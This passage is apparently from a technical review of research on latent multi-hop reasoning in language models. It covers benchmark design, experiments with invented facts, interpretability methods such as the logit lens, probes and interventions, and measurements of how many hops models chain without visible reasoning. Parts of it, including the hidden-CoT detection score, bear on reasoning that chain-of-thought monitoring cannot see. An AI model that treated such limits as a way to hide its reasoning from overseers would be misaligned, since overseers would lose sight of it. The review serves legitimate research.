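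2. They searched about 4.8 billion documents from six public training corpora and dropped every question whose first and last items appeared in the same document. This cut about 100,000 questions to 7,232.
3. They dropped right answers that a model could have guessed. To find these, they asked each question again without naming the person, or without the first hop at all, and checked whether the model still gave the right answer.
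4. They dropped replies that listed several candidates or wrote out the bridge entity.

Suppose a model takes both reasoning steps on 50 of 100 questions and gives a default answer to the other 50. The default is right for 20 of the 100 questions, split evenly between these two groups. The model then answers 60 questions correctly, ten of them by luck. The guessing filter drops the 20 questions where the default is right. The model answers 40 of the remaining 80 correctly, which matches the true rate of 50%.

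The document search is less exact because most companies do not publish their training text. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the check with Google Search, and scores on some types of question stayed high.

Their measure, latent composability, is the share of the remaining questions that a model answers correctly when it knows both single facts. It equals one minus the compositionality gap, after the filters. They tested 41 models, and the two best were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both from 2024:

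| Bridge entity | Questions in the dataset | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All types | 7,232 | 8.4% | 7.6% |

With a chain of thought, GPT-4o answered 92.8% of the questions correctly, so it could combine the facts once it wrote the bridge down.

The overall scores are weak evidence about two-hop reasoning in general, because a year is the bridge in 96% of the questions. This imbalance arose because the document search removed most questions with other types of bridge. If the country and year categories had been weighted equally, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have scored about 45%.

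Yang and colleagues suspect that country questions are easier because training text more often presents facts about a country together. Names may also still help. A university's name can suggest its country without containing it, whereas a person's name gives no such clue to their birth year. A model that guesses the country from the university's name only has to recall the national anthem.

Average composability was about three times as high on a dataset with almost the same mix of questions but no filters against shortcuts.

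Yang and colleagues could check all the training text of one small model, OLMo 7B, in the order it was used. At some point in training, the model could recall both facts behind 110 two-hop questions that it was unlikely to answer correctly by guessing. It answered 13 of these correctly at some stage, and for 12 of those it had learned the single facts first. No training sequence contained both ends of these chains. Thirteen is a small number, but this is some of the cleanest evidence that ordinary training can produce latent two-hop reasoning.

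SOCRATES contains no comparisons, because guessing is hard to rule out when there are only two possible answers. If a model knows the answer to a share *k* of comparisons and guesses the rest, its accuracy is

*A* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, so *k* = 2*A* − 1.

A model that scored 75% on comparison questions with two options would be guessing on about half of them, but we couldn't tell which half. Controls for these questions therefore have to apply to whole sets, such as the cue-balanced pairs that Lehmann and colleagues used.

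### Results from newer models

In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open models with reasoning turned off. Their questions chain real facts, such as "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" They scored a model on a chain only if it correctly answered a separate question about each fact. Recent models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families answered 37% to 64% of the two-hop questions from memory.

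That is far above 8%, but much of the difference could come from the questions. Detkov and colleagues removed chains whose non-neighbouring items are directly linked in Wikidata, but they did not search training text for documents that mention both items. Many pages about Steven Spielberg give his year of birth and also mention *Jaws*, so a model could have learned to associate the film with the year. The mix of bridge entities also differs from that in SOCRATES. Frontier models can chain natural facts too, according to *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*.

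A comparison within the study is more informative. When Detkov and colleagues put the facts in the prompt, using invented names and mixing in 16 decoy chains, the same models answered every two-hop question correctly. So the models could follow a chain of facts, but they lost accuracy when they had to recall the facts themselves.

### Sorting questions by how a model answers them

In *Unveiling Internal Reasoning Modes in LLMs*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried to separate latent reasoning from factual shortcuts question by question. They counted an answer as a shortcut if the model could still produce it when they hid part of the question, such as the subject or one of the relations. They counted an answer as latent reasoning if no shortcut worked, the question had a single answer, and the model named the expected bridge when it wrote out a chain of thought.

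Llama 2 7B used shortcuts on 1,878 of 4,728 questions and latent reasoning on 328, a ratio of almost six to one. A distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 32 billion parameters used shortcuts on 1,930 of 5,455 questions and latent reasoning on 523, a ratio of almost four to one.

These labels are imperfect. If a model still answers "Paris" when part of a question about the Eiffel Tower is missing, a shortcut exists, but the model may have used France as an intermediate step when given the whole question. Naming France in a chain of thought also does not prove that the model used France when it answered directly.

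The researchers then looked for a difference in the hidden states. At the last token of the subject, they converted the hidden state into a ranking of the model's vocabulary and took the top 1,000 tokens. The attribute rate, AR, is the share of these that appear in Wikipedia passages about a given entity. Their measure compares the rate for the bridge, *b*, with the rate for the final answer, *o*:

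ARR = log(AR(*b*) / AR(*o*)).

A positive ARR means that the hidden state relates more to the bridge than to the answer. In Llama 2 7B, the rate for the bridge was 58% on latent-reasoning questions and 5% on shortcuts, while the rate for the answer was 38% and 35%. Classifying each question by the sign of its ARR reproduced the original labels 86% to 92% of the time, depending on the model and the group.

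This agreement makes the labels less likely to be arbitrary, but it does not validate them independently, because the researchers had no other way to know which route a model took. They also left out the questions that fitted neither group, which were more than half of the questions for Llama 2 7B. An intervention gives the labels firmer support. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on text that repeatedly placed subjects and answers together, the bridge's rate on latent-reasoning questions fell from 58% to 27%, while the answer's rate barely changed.

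### Early experiments with invented people

It is hard to know whether a test question was in the training data of a model trained on internet text. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li avoided this problem in the 2023 instalment of *Physics of Language Models* by training small models on the biographies of 100,000 invented people. They then trained each model to answer a type of question about some of these people and tested it on the others, whose biographies were also in its training data.

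The models did badly even on simple questions about facts they could state. After training on 10,000 people, a model judged whether someone was born in an even-numbered month with about 75% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Allen-Zhu and Li also gave each of 100 university subjects an invented rank. After training on 50,000 people, a model correctly identified which of two people had studied the higher-ranked subject only 54% of the time. When it first wrote down what each person had studied, it was right more than 99% of the time.

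Allen-Zhu and Li also asked GPT-4 to compare the birth dates of real celebrities without a chain of thought. It was right 71.1% of the time for people born between 1900 and 1950, but only 52.3% for those born between 1900 and 1910, although it could state their birth dates 99% of the time. They suggest that the amount of relevant training data explains the difference.

The result also looks like a distance effect. If birth dates were evenly spread, two people from the longer period would be about 17 years apart on average, and two from the shorter period about 3 years apart. The noisy-recall formula gives 71% for the longer period if each recalled date is off by about 19 years. With the same error, it predicts about 55% for the shorter period, close to what GPT-4 scored. Errors of 19 years are hard to reconcile with a model that states the dates correctly. GPT-4 may have compared rough estimates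 of when each person lived instead of the dates it could have stated.

A year later, Wang and colleagues showed that small transformers can learn to compare stored values if training continues long enough. Their models saw single facts and comparisons together from the start, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li taught comparisons only after the biographies, which may explain the different results. Wang and colleagues left some facts out of all the multi-step training questions (5% of the facts for chains and 10% for comparisons), so the models saw these facts only on their own.

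After very long training, the models could compare entities using the held-out facts, but they hadn't learned to chain those facts even after 2 million steps. Chaining failed because it needs a copy of the second fact in the upper layers, whereas comparison needs only the facts in the lower layers. Nothing in training encourages the model to store that copy if the fact never comes second in a training question.

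Wang and colleagues also explain why the models switched from memorising to reasoning. Suppose there are *N* single facts and φ training questions for each. Memorising everything means storing (1 + φ)*N* items, while a model that chains facts needs at most 2*N*, one copy for each half of the network. With φ = 9, that is 10*N* items against at most 2*N*. Training penalises large weights, which gradually favours the solution that stores less. In line with this, the models learned to generalise sooner when φ was higher, while adding more data at the same φ made no difference.

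### Does the ability carry over to new facts?

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* examines in more detail where such models fail, by holding out facts from the first hop, the second hop or both. The models eventually succeeded when only the first fact had not been chained before, but always failed when the second had not.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, asked whether a model that has learned to chain facts can use facts it learns later. ("Grokking" is generalisation that appears long after a model has fitted its training data.) They taught 2,000 new facts to transformers that share parameters across layers, which can learn to chain held-out facts. The models could use a new fact in the first hop almost immediately. When the new fact was in the second hop, they often found the correct bridge but failed to reach the answer.

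Some of their models had learned to answer unseen two-hop questions without passing through the bridge entity. He and colleagues call these "fake grokked". These models scored as well on the original test as those that used the bridge, and their accuracy had the same late rise. The difference appeared only with new facts, which the fake grokked models could memorise but not combine with old ones. High accuracy on unseen questions was therefore not enough to show that a model used the bridge entity, even though the researchers controlled all the training data.

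### Facts learned apart, together or from real text

Balesni and colleagues used invented facts to test models that people actually use. The first version of their paper, from 2024, was titled *The Two-Hop Curse*. The November 2025 revision reports a more mixed result.

Researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on facts about 693 invented couples and birthplaces. For 450 of these, the training data included the two-hop question and its answer so that the models could learn the task. For the other 243, it included only the two individual facts, in separate documents, with each fact worded 30 ways.

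The models could state the single facts and usually combined them when using a chain of thought. Without one, their accuracy on the 243 unseen questions was at chance. For the two open models, the researchers also measured the probability of the right answer, which was no higher than that of a randomly chosen answer from the test set. These two models therefore showed no sign of partial success that accuracy might miss.

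Storing the facts in the wrong order across layers should by itself leave accuracy near 50%, so it cannot fully explain Llama's failure. When Balesni and colleagues forced Llama to store the first facts in layers 0 to 12 and the second facts in layers 12 to 24, it still failed. Training it to represent the bridge entity in its hidden states did not help either.

The models did better in three other conditions:

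- **Shared document.** When both facts about a couple appeared in the same training document, Llama answered some two-hop questions correctly.
- **Shared prompt.** Llama also succeeded on some questions when the researchers put the facts in the prompt, mixed with those of ten other couples.
- **One natural fact.** Llama learned only the first fact, such as an invented person's favourite programming language, and already knew the second, such as who created the language. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly.

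The success with shared documents is weaker evidence of two-step reasoning than it seems. Balesni and colleagues point out that when Russ and Showing appear in the same document, the model can learn to predict one directly from the other. Yang and colleagues designed SOCRATES to exclude this shortcut.

Some models fail even when the prompt supplies the facts and they don't need to recall them. The November 2026 instalment of *Physics of Language Models* used a prompt that gave three people's birth years, said that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked for the birth year of one of the others. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time. Transformers with fewer than 8 billion parameters stayed near that level, and those with 8 billion reached about 50%. These models had only been pretrained, on 1 trillion tokens, whereas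 Llama had also been trained to follow instructions.

The condition with one natural fact gives the strongest positive result. The person is invented, so no training text can link them to the language's creator. Llama gave only about 65% of the second facts correctly when asked directly, so its 20% score means it answered roughly three in ten of the questions for which it could supply the second fact.

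Balesni and colleagues found this success surprising and did not explain it. One possible reason is that the new fact came first, since in the experiments with small transformers a new fact works in the first hop but not in the second. The second fact came from ordinary text, where, unlike an invented fact, it may often have followed a description of the language instead of its name. Reversing the order, with a natural first fact and an invented second one, would test this explanation.

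A model's score on real facts can overstate its reasoning, because the model may have used memorised links instead. A chance-level score on invented facts doesn't show that models cannot chain facts without writing out the steps, since the same Llama model could do so when one of the facts was natural.

### What a sound test needs

A test of latent reasoning has to guard against false successes and false failures, and the two need different controls.

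To rule out memorised answers, researchers can search the training text to check that no document links the start of a chain to its end, or invent the starting item so that no such document exists. To account for guesses, they can measure how often the model is right without the key information, since lucky guesses are common when a dataset has few possible answers. They should also report results separately for each type of bridge, because an average over SOCRATES hides the gap between results for countries and years.

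Another check is to make small changes to the question. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) does this with maths problems that a model answers correctly without any reasoning text. Some edits change the problem's meaning, which works like changing Tesla's age at death. Others reword the problem but keep its meaning. After rewording, a model that reasons should give the same answer, while one that has memorised the problem may not.

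To rule out false failures, researchers need evidence that the model could have passed. The model should know each fact when it answers without chain of thought, and be able to combine the facts when it writes out its reasoning. It also helps to include a condition in which the model is likely to succeed, such as one that pairs an invented fact with a natural one. If the model fails there too, the prompt or the training may be at fault, and the result is weak evidence about latent reasoning.

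### What invented facts cost in realism

Fine-tuning may not store a fact the way pretraining does. Balesni and colleagues used many wordings of each fact to reduce the difference, and they note that facts learned either way share some known weaknesses. But their data contained just one two-hop question for every two single facts, and Wang and colleagues found that a low ratio of two-hop questions to single facts slows the switch from memorising to reasoning. Nobody knows this ratio in real training text.

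Real text also mentions related facts together in ways that invented datasets leave out. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small models on biographies of invented people and added two-hop statements about some of them. With the best mixture, the models correctly answered 76% of new two-hop questions about the people in those statements, but only 1% or 2% of those about everyone else, even though they knew most of the single facts. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether long natural documents, which mention many related facts, could have the same effect as the added statements.

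The training method can also change the result. Many controlled studies train the model to predict only the final answer, while a real language model learns to predict every token. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, compared the two methods on chains whose bridge entity had never served as a bridge in training. A standard transformer answered at most 1.2% of them correctly under either method.

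Zhang and Chen then built a looped model that passes the bridge from one loop to the next as if it were an input token. In the version they studied most closely, final accuracy on these chains was between 96% and 100% when the model learned to predict only answers. When it learned to predict every token, accuracy peaked at 50% to 98%, depending on the run, and then fell to between 14% and 86%. During the decline, the model could still recall both facts but became worse at using the second.

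## Do measurements inside the model agree with its errors?

A test can rule out memorised answers and guesses without showing how a model reached its answer. In work by He and colleagues, some small transformers answered unseen two-hop questions without passing through the bridge entity, and their scores on the original test did not reveal this. Researchers with access to a model's hidden states can look for the unwritten step directly.

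### Three ways to look inside

The logit lens reads a hidden state through the model's own output vocabulary. It takes the step that normally turns the last layer's hidden state into next-token probabilities and applies it to a hidden state *h* from an earlier layer:

probabilities = softmax(*W* · norm(*h*)).

Here norm rescales the hidden state, the matrix *W* gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If "86" ranks near the top at a layer halfway through the model while it answers the Tesla question, Tesla's age can be read from the hidden state at that layer. The method is unreliable in early layers, where hidden states are not yet in the format that the output step expects. It also reads one token at a time, so researchers usually look for the first token of a name.

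A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to predict a quantity from a model's hidden states. For example, a researcher might collect hidden states for thousands of people with known birth years, fit a formula that predicts the year, and test it on other people. Probes can find information that doesn't correspond to any single word. But because a probe learns from the researcher's labels, it can pick up a pattern that does not affect the model's answers.

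The third tool is an intervention, which changes a hidden state during the forward pass to see whether the answer changes. Researchers can push the state in a chosen direction or replace part of it with the same part from another question, as in the experiment on 110 cm and 1.2 m. If replacing 86 with 79 turned "radon" into "gold", the later layers must have been using the number.

Interventions are necessary because information can be readable without being used. For example, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 short passages in languages such as Spanish and read its hidden states with a Jacobian lens. The Jacobian lens refines the logit lens by multiplying *h* by a matrix that corrects for the change in format between layers. The word "Spanish" was readable whether the model had to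 name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the passage or spot a switch to another language.

The researchers then swapped the "Spanish" part of the hidden states for "French". The model's answer for a famous author changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Across eight passages, the swap changed nearly every answer that named the language or depended on naming it, and hardly affected the other two tasks. The model evidently used another record of the language to continue the text.

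### An early test of both hops

*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) was among the first papers to look for both hops inside a model. It tested Llama 2 models on prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

For the first hop, the researchers checked whether the hidden states favoured "Stevie" more than when the prompt named a different song, "Thriller". At the best layer, this happened 71% of the time in the 7-billion-parameter model and 78% in the 70-billion-parameter model, against 50% by chance. For the second hop, they shifted the hidden state towards "Stevie" and checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The predictions moved closer 61% to 65% of the time, with no improvement in larger models.

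Prompts passed both tests about 40% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The rate varied widely between kinds of question. In the largest model, it was above 64% for 12 of the 52 kinds. A prompt passed if the measure moved in the right direction by any amount, so a pass shows that the model had some pathway of this kind, but not that the pathway decided its answer.

### Two routes to a right answer

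Khandelwal and Pavlick asked what happens inside a model when it gets a two-step question right. They built 18 tasks, including translating a word's antonym into Spanish, finding the capital of a landmark's country, adding 100 to a number and doubling the result, and giving the birth year of a film's director. Each prompt showed ten examples of inputs and answers, then a new input, such as *Cape Fear* in the film task. The film prompts never mentioned directors, because naming that step might have encouraged the model to take it.

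Their figures for how the compositionality gap changes with model size came from four of these 18 tasks. Across all 18, Llama 3 3B failed 20% to 100% of the questions whose single steps it could answer, depending on the task. For the internal analysis, they kept only the 12 tasks on which this model combined the steps correctly at least ten times.

They then used the logit lens to look for the intermediate answer, such as Martin Scorsese for *Cape Fear*. They scored how readable it was by its reciprocal rank:

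reciprocal rank = 1 / (position in the lens's ranking of tokens).

The score is 1 if the intermediate answer ranks first, 0.5 if it ranks second and 0.1 if it ranks tenth. Each question's score is the highest at any layer and any input token.

In 82% of the correct answers, the score was either at least 0.5, meaning the intermediate answer reached the top two somewhere in the model, or below 0.1, meaning it never reached the top ten. Khandelwal and Pavlick call the processing compositional when the score is high and direct when it is low. Nearly every antonym question was compositional, with the English antonym becoming readable before its Spanish translation. Film questions were nearly all direct, and the birth year appeared without the director becoming readable first.

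A model's accuracy on a task was a poor guide to how it processed the task. Across tasks, the readability of the intermediate answer explained only 22% of the variation in accuracy (r² = 0.22), and with 12 tasks, chance could produce a correlation of that size. In four other models, the figure ranged from 8% to 45%. Intermediate answers were readable on many questions that the model got wrong. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, the intermediate answer looked clearer when the model was right than when it was wrong, which they attribute to different tasks dominating the two pools.

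These results make the evidence from ordinary two-hop questions harder to interpret. For example, ImplicitHop asks for the birth year of the director of *Jaws*. Llama 3 3B mostly answered questions of this kind without the intermediate answer, here the director, being readable inside the model. Larger models may handle such questions differently, but a correct answer would not show whether they do.

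The logit lens might have missed the director. To check, Khandelwal and Pavlick copied hidden states between questions. While the model was translating the antonym of one word into Spanish, they inserted a hidden state from a question about the German antonym of another word. The Spanish antonym of the second word became more likely, although neither question asked for it. So the inserted state must have carried the second word's antonym, and later layers must have translated it. The effects were smaller on questions classed as direct, as expected if the model relied less on an intermediate for those questions. But they were also small on some compositional questions, such as those about a product's manufacturer.

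### Why some tasks skip the middle step

The best predictor of the route was how the model represents a task's inputs and outputs. An embedding is the list of numbers that a model starts from for each input token. The output step holds a similar list for every token that the model can produce. Khandelwal and Pavlick tested whether adding one fixed list of numbers could get from a task's inputs to its answers:

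*e*(input) + *t* ≈ *u*(answer),

where *e* is the input's embedding, *u* is the answer's list in the output step, and *t* is the same for every question in the task. They fitted *t* on 100 examples and measured how close it came on the rest.

The intermediate answer was less readable on tasks where this shortcut worked better (r² = 0.65 across tasks, and 0.61 to 0.75 in four other models). A plausible explanation is that when training has placed inputs and answers in matching arrangements, the model can go almost directly from one to the other, and it computes the intermediate answer only when it can't do this.

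The correlation does not establish this. It fell to 0.30 when the researchers read the hidden states by a different method. Near misses also raise the closeness score, so a task whose answers all resemble one another, such as predicting birth years, could score well even if the shift could not identify the right year.

### Moving a birth year

In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model uses the two values it recalls to answer comparison questions such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" They first removed people whose dates Llama 3 8B could not state. On the remaining 5,000 pairs, the model's accuracy ranged from 50% to 76%, depending on the wording.

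A regression probe recovered people's birth years from the hidden state at the last token of each name, with an R² above 0.8. The researchers then took the direction in the hidden state most closely tied to birth year, *v*, and pushed the second person's hidden state along it:

*h* → *h* + α*v*/‖*v*‖,

where ‖*v*‖ is the length of *v* and α sets the size of the push. This reversed more of the yes-or-no answers than a push in a random direction did. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B gave similar results. Pushes had an effect only in about the first half of the layers, perhaps because by then the model had already passed the information from the name to the position where it forms its answer.

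The experiment also tested latitude. A probe could read it with an R² above 0.8 too, but the model's best accuracy at comparing latitudes was 56%, and pushing along the latitude direction had little more effect than pushing in a random direction. The model apparently had usable information about where places are but made little use of it in the comparison, so a good probe is not enough to show that a model uses the information the probe finds.

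Even for birth years, the result could be more specific. El-Shangiti and colleagues counted every reversed answer, whichever way it changed. A direction tied to birth year may also encode related information, such as a person's profession, and a random direction is a weak control.

The distance effect allows a stricter test than counting reversals. Suppose a push makes the model place the second person's birth ten years later, and each recalled year is off by about 5 years. If the second person was really born five years before the first, the noisy-recall formula predicts that the push will reverse about 52% of answers. If the second person was born 20 years earlier, it should reverse only about 8%. It should reverse no answers where the model already places the second person later. There is no reason to expect a general disturbance to follow this pattern, so a match would tie the internal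 measurement much more closely to the model's errors.

### When the probe does better than the model

A probe sometimes gets a comparison right when the model gets it wrong. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" The models were right 50% to 70% of the time. A linear classifier probe trained on their hidden states picked the larger number 94% to 99% of the time.

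Errors in a model's answers need not come from errors in its internal values. Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B almost always chose the second number in the prompt, whatever the two numbers were, so their accuracy was close to 50%. Yet a probe could read the size of each number fairly well. A researcher who saw only the answers might have concluded that the models did not represent the numbers' sizes. Because both numbers were in the prompt, the task did not test recall.

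The classifier could succeed even if the models had not compared the numbers. A linear classifier adds up weighted quantities, so if a hidden state contains the sizes of both numbers, the classifier can subtract one from the other. Yuchi and colleagues found some evidence against this explanation by training probes to estimate each number separately and comparing the estimates. The accuracy of this method dropped to chance for numbers within about 15% of each other, but in four of the seven models the direct classifier did much better on close pairs. This suggests that those models had already worked out some of the comparison.

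The probes and the models also faced slightly different prompts, since only the models saw a worked example. Fine-tuning raised the models' average accuracy from 57% to 92%, or to 95% when it also trained them to make the comparison readable to a probe. The researchers still caution that probing "reveals representation, not usage", because they never changed the hidden states directly while a model was answering.

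### A score that mixes behaviour and internals

Singh, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, tried to combine both kinds of evidence in one number, the Hidden CoT Detection Score. They asked each question in three ways: with an instruction to reason step by step, with an instruction to give only the answer, and with a neutral prompt that said nothing about reasoning. For each reply they recorded six measures:

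- the time taken per token
- the model's average uncertainty about the next token
- the trend in that uncertainty over the reply
- whether rewording the question changed the answer
- whether an irrelevant sentence about a barking dog reduced accuracy
- how much accuracy fell when they suppressed the hidden states of influential reasoning steps

The score compares distances between the replies on these measures:

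score = *D*(neutral, answer only) − *D*(neutral, step by step).

A positive score means the neutral reply is closer to step-by-step reasoning than to a direct answer. On 50 school maths problems, the score was +1.87 for Qwen3-4B Thinking and +1.41 for Qwen3-4B Instruct.

Reply length seriously confounded the score. Before the researchers adjusted for it, the score was high even for questions as simple as 8 × 6, because neutral replies were longer than bare answers. After the adjustment, the score was significantly above zero in only one of eight checks on simple questions, and barely so. In an earlier abstract, Singh and colleagues had reported a clear positive score for the Instruct model on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. That score was no longer statistically significant after the adjustment.

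Despite its name, the score is poor evidence of hidden reasoning, because a model that writes out its working without being told to will score highly even if none of its reasoning is hidden. Neutral replies were often long, visible text, with a median of 254 tokens for the Instruct model on StrategyQA and 1,012 for the Thinking model.

The score is also almost entirely behavioural. The only measure based on interventions could not be calculated for most replies and was usually zero for the rest. In one set of runs, 33 of its non-zero values were positive and 37 were negative, and dropping the measure barely changed the result. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the score does not prove that an unwritten trace exists.

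### When behaviour and internals agree or conflict

Keeping the two kinds of evidence separate makes it easier to see what each combination supports.

| Answers | Hidden states | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the intended steps | The intermediate answer is readable, and changing it changes the final answer as predicted | The model used the intermediate on these questions |
| Fit the intended steps | The intermediate is readable, but changing it has no effect | The answer came by another route, or the change missed another copy |
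| Fit the intended steps | No intermediate is readable | Undecided: the model went straight to the answer, or the tool missed the step |
| Wrong, though the model knows the facts | The intermediate is readable | Recall probably worked and a later step failed |

Gurnee and colleagues provide the clearest case of agreement. They asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Claude answered "8", and they could read "spider" in its middle layers. When they swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer became "6". The researchers deliberately caused this inherited error by supplying the wrong intermediate. Across 50 such questions, the swap produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

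The swap might have worked only because "spider" already carries some trace of "8". To check, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% of the network's depth earlier than swapping the numbers, so the model was using the animal before it had the number. The failed trials are harder to interpret, because the model could have used a direct route to the answer or kept a copy of "spider" that the swap did not reach.

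Internal measurements can also help locate an error. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, asked DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 for sums such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon. They placed filler tokens, such as a row of dots, before the answer to give the models more positions to compute on. When DeepSeek V3 was right, the first number was readable early in the dots, the second later, and their sum in the last layers just before the answer. When it was wrong, both numbers were still readable but the correct sum was not.

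The missing sum is weak evidence by itself. In the last layers the lens nearly matches the model's output, so when the model answers wrongly, the lens almost certainly won't rank the right answer first. The two readable numbers are more informative, because they show that the model had recalled both facts and probably failed to add them.

An intervention supports this interpretation. Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions that differed in one of the two facts and copied the stored information at the dots from the first question into the second. This moved the first question's answer up 70 places in the second question's ranking of possible answers. Copying only the 12 positions where the changed number was readable moved it up 65 places, while copying the other 41 positions moved it up only 12 places.

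The same experiment shows why an unreadable intermediate value is weak evidence that the model didn't use it. Without the dots, DeepSeek V3 still got some sums right, but the two numbers were only faintly readable. The model probably still used them, doing similar work in less space, where the lens could not separate the parts. Some of the direct answers that Khandelwal and Pavlick found could have the same explanation.

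Even when intermediate entities are readable, they may not appear in the expected order. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied questions that chained two to four facts and that models had answered correctly. They copied hidden states into a separate prompt and recorded which entities the model then named. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity in two-hop questions first became readable at layer 4.6 on average, and the answer at layer 10.1. In four-hop questions the order reversed, with the final answer readable by layer 4.2 and the first bridge entity at layer 5.6.

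Liu and colleagues suggest that early layers recall many related facts at once, possibly including the answer, and that later layers select from them. Readings from early layers are noisy, but the reversal remained after the researchers filtered out unreliable readings. An answer that is readable before any bridge entity could also come from a direct association with the question, while the model recalls the bridge entities alongside it.

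Such associations are less likely in arithmetic with unfamiliar numbers. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the lens's ranking in that order. Changing hidden states at different depths confirmed that the model used the values in the same order.

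## How many steps can models take without visible reasoning?

A model has a fixed number of layers, so one forward pass can perform only a limited number of steps that depend on one another.

### Serial and parallel steps

Steps are serial when each depends on the result of the previous one, as in the Tesla question, and parallel when they can happen at the same time, as when a model recalls the ages at which Tesla and Euler died.

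Extra positions in the text help more with parallel steps than with sequential ones. Since each layer takes input only from the layer below, a model that finds Tesla's age at layer 20 cannot use the number before layer 21, even at a later position. If each lookup takes 15 layers, a 60-layer model can do at most four lookups in sequence, whether the text has 50 positions or 5,000. But with 5,000 positions, it can do many separate lookups at the same time.

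Combining parallel results takes a small number of serial steps. To add eight numbers in three rounds, a network can add four pairs at once, then add the four totals in two pairs, then add the last two totals. Adding *n* numbers takes about log₂ *n* rounds, so adding a thousand takes ten.

Extra positions may still help with a chain indirectly. The model can try the same lookup at several positions, which could make recall more reliable or let the model finish the lookup in an earlier layer. Extra positions cannot make the chain longer than the number of layers allows.

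### Chains of two, three and four facts

Around the end of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tested how far models could chain facts learned in training. Each question in his dataset starts from a whole number, such as an element's atomic number or a person's age at death. The model must use that number to identify an element, a US state by the order in which it joined the union, or the winner of an award in the year 1900 plus the number. Longer chains add another fact, such as the state's flower or the winner's year of birth. One three-hop question asks for the flower of the state whose place in the order of joining equals Alexander Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state was Nebraska, and its flower is the goldenrod.

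Greenblatt chose question types with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common one would score below 5%, and applied the same rule to the intermediate values. He also avoided phrases such as "17th US president", which appears alongside Andrew Johnson's name so often that a model may treat it as another name for him. Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single hops correctly, and 96.8% of the full chains when it could reason in writing, so missing knowledge explains few of its failures.

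Without written reasoning, Greenblatt's results at the end of 2025 were:

| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, with filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

The filler was a count from 1 to 300, placed after the question. GPT-4, a much older model, got 9.7% of two-hop and 3.9% of three-hop questions right. Newer models were not always better; Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4. Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions.

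The fall at four hops is steeper than a steady risk of failure would produce. Suppose a model knows every single fact and passes each result on to the next hop with probability *q*. Its accuracy on a chain of *n* hops is then

P(correct) = *q*ⁿ⁻¹.

Gemini scored 60% on two hops, so *q* is 0.6. This predicts 36% on three hops, close to the actual 34%, and 22% on four hops, well above chance. Gemini's failure to reach 22% on four hops suggests that it ran out of layers, though the comparison is rough because longer chains use a different mix of facts.

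Accuracy depends on which facts the questions use as well as on the number of hops. When Greenblatt kept only two-hop questions about facts he thought more prominent, Opus 4's accuracy rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. A claim that a model "can do two hops" therefore holds only for a particular set of questions.

The Gemini figures are also uncertain because users cannot turn off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's reply to make it answer immediately, limited replies to 20 tokens, and marked any reply that contained reasoning as wrong. The model might still have reasoned in text that the interface did not return. He put the chance that this greatly inflated the scores at slightly under 10%. The four-hop results are evidence against this, since written reasoning should have raised those scores too.

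Models may now be able to manage four hops. In informal tests in autumn 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could answer questions with about four or five hops, even when some of the facts were fairly obscure, while another model, Sol, managed two or three. These counts are approximate because the tests were unsystematic and had no error bars.

### Adding facts instead of chaining them

A sum of recalled facts can need as many lookups as a chain, but the model can do the sum's lookups in parallel. If the number of layers limits how many steps a model can take in sequence, sums should be easier than chains.

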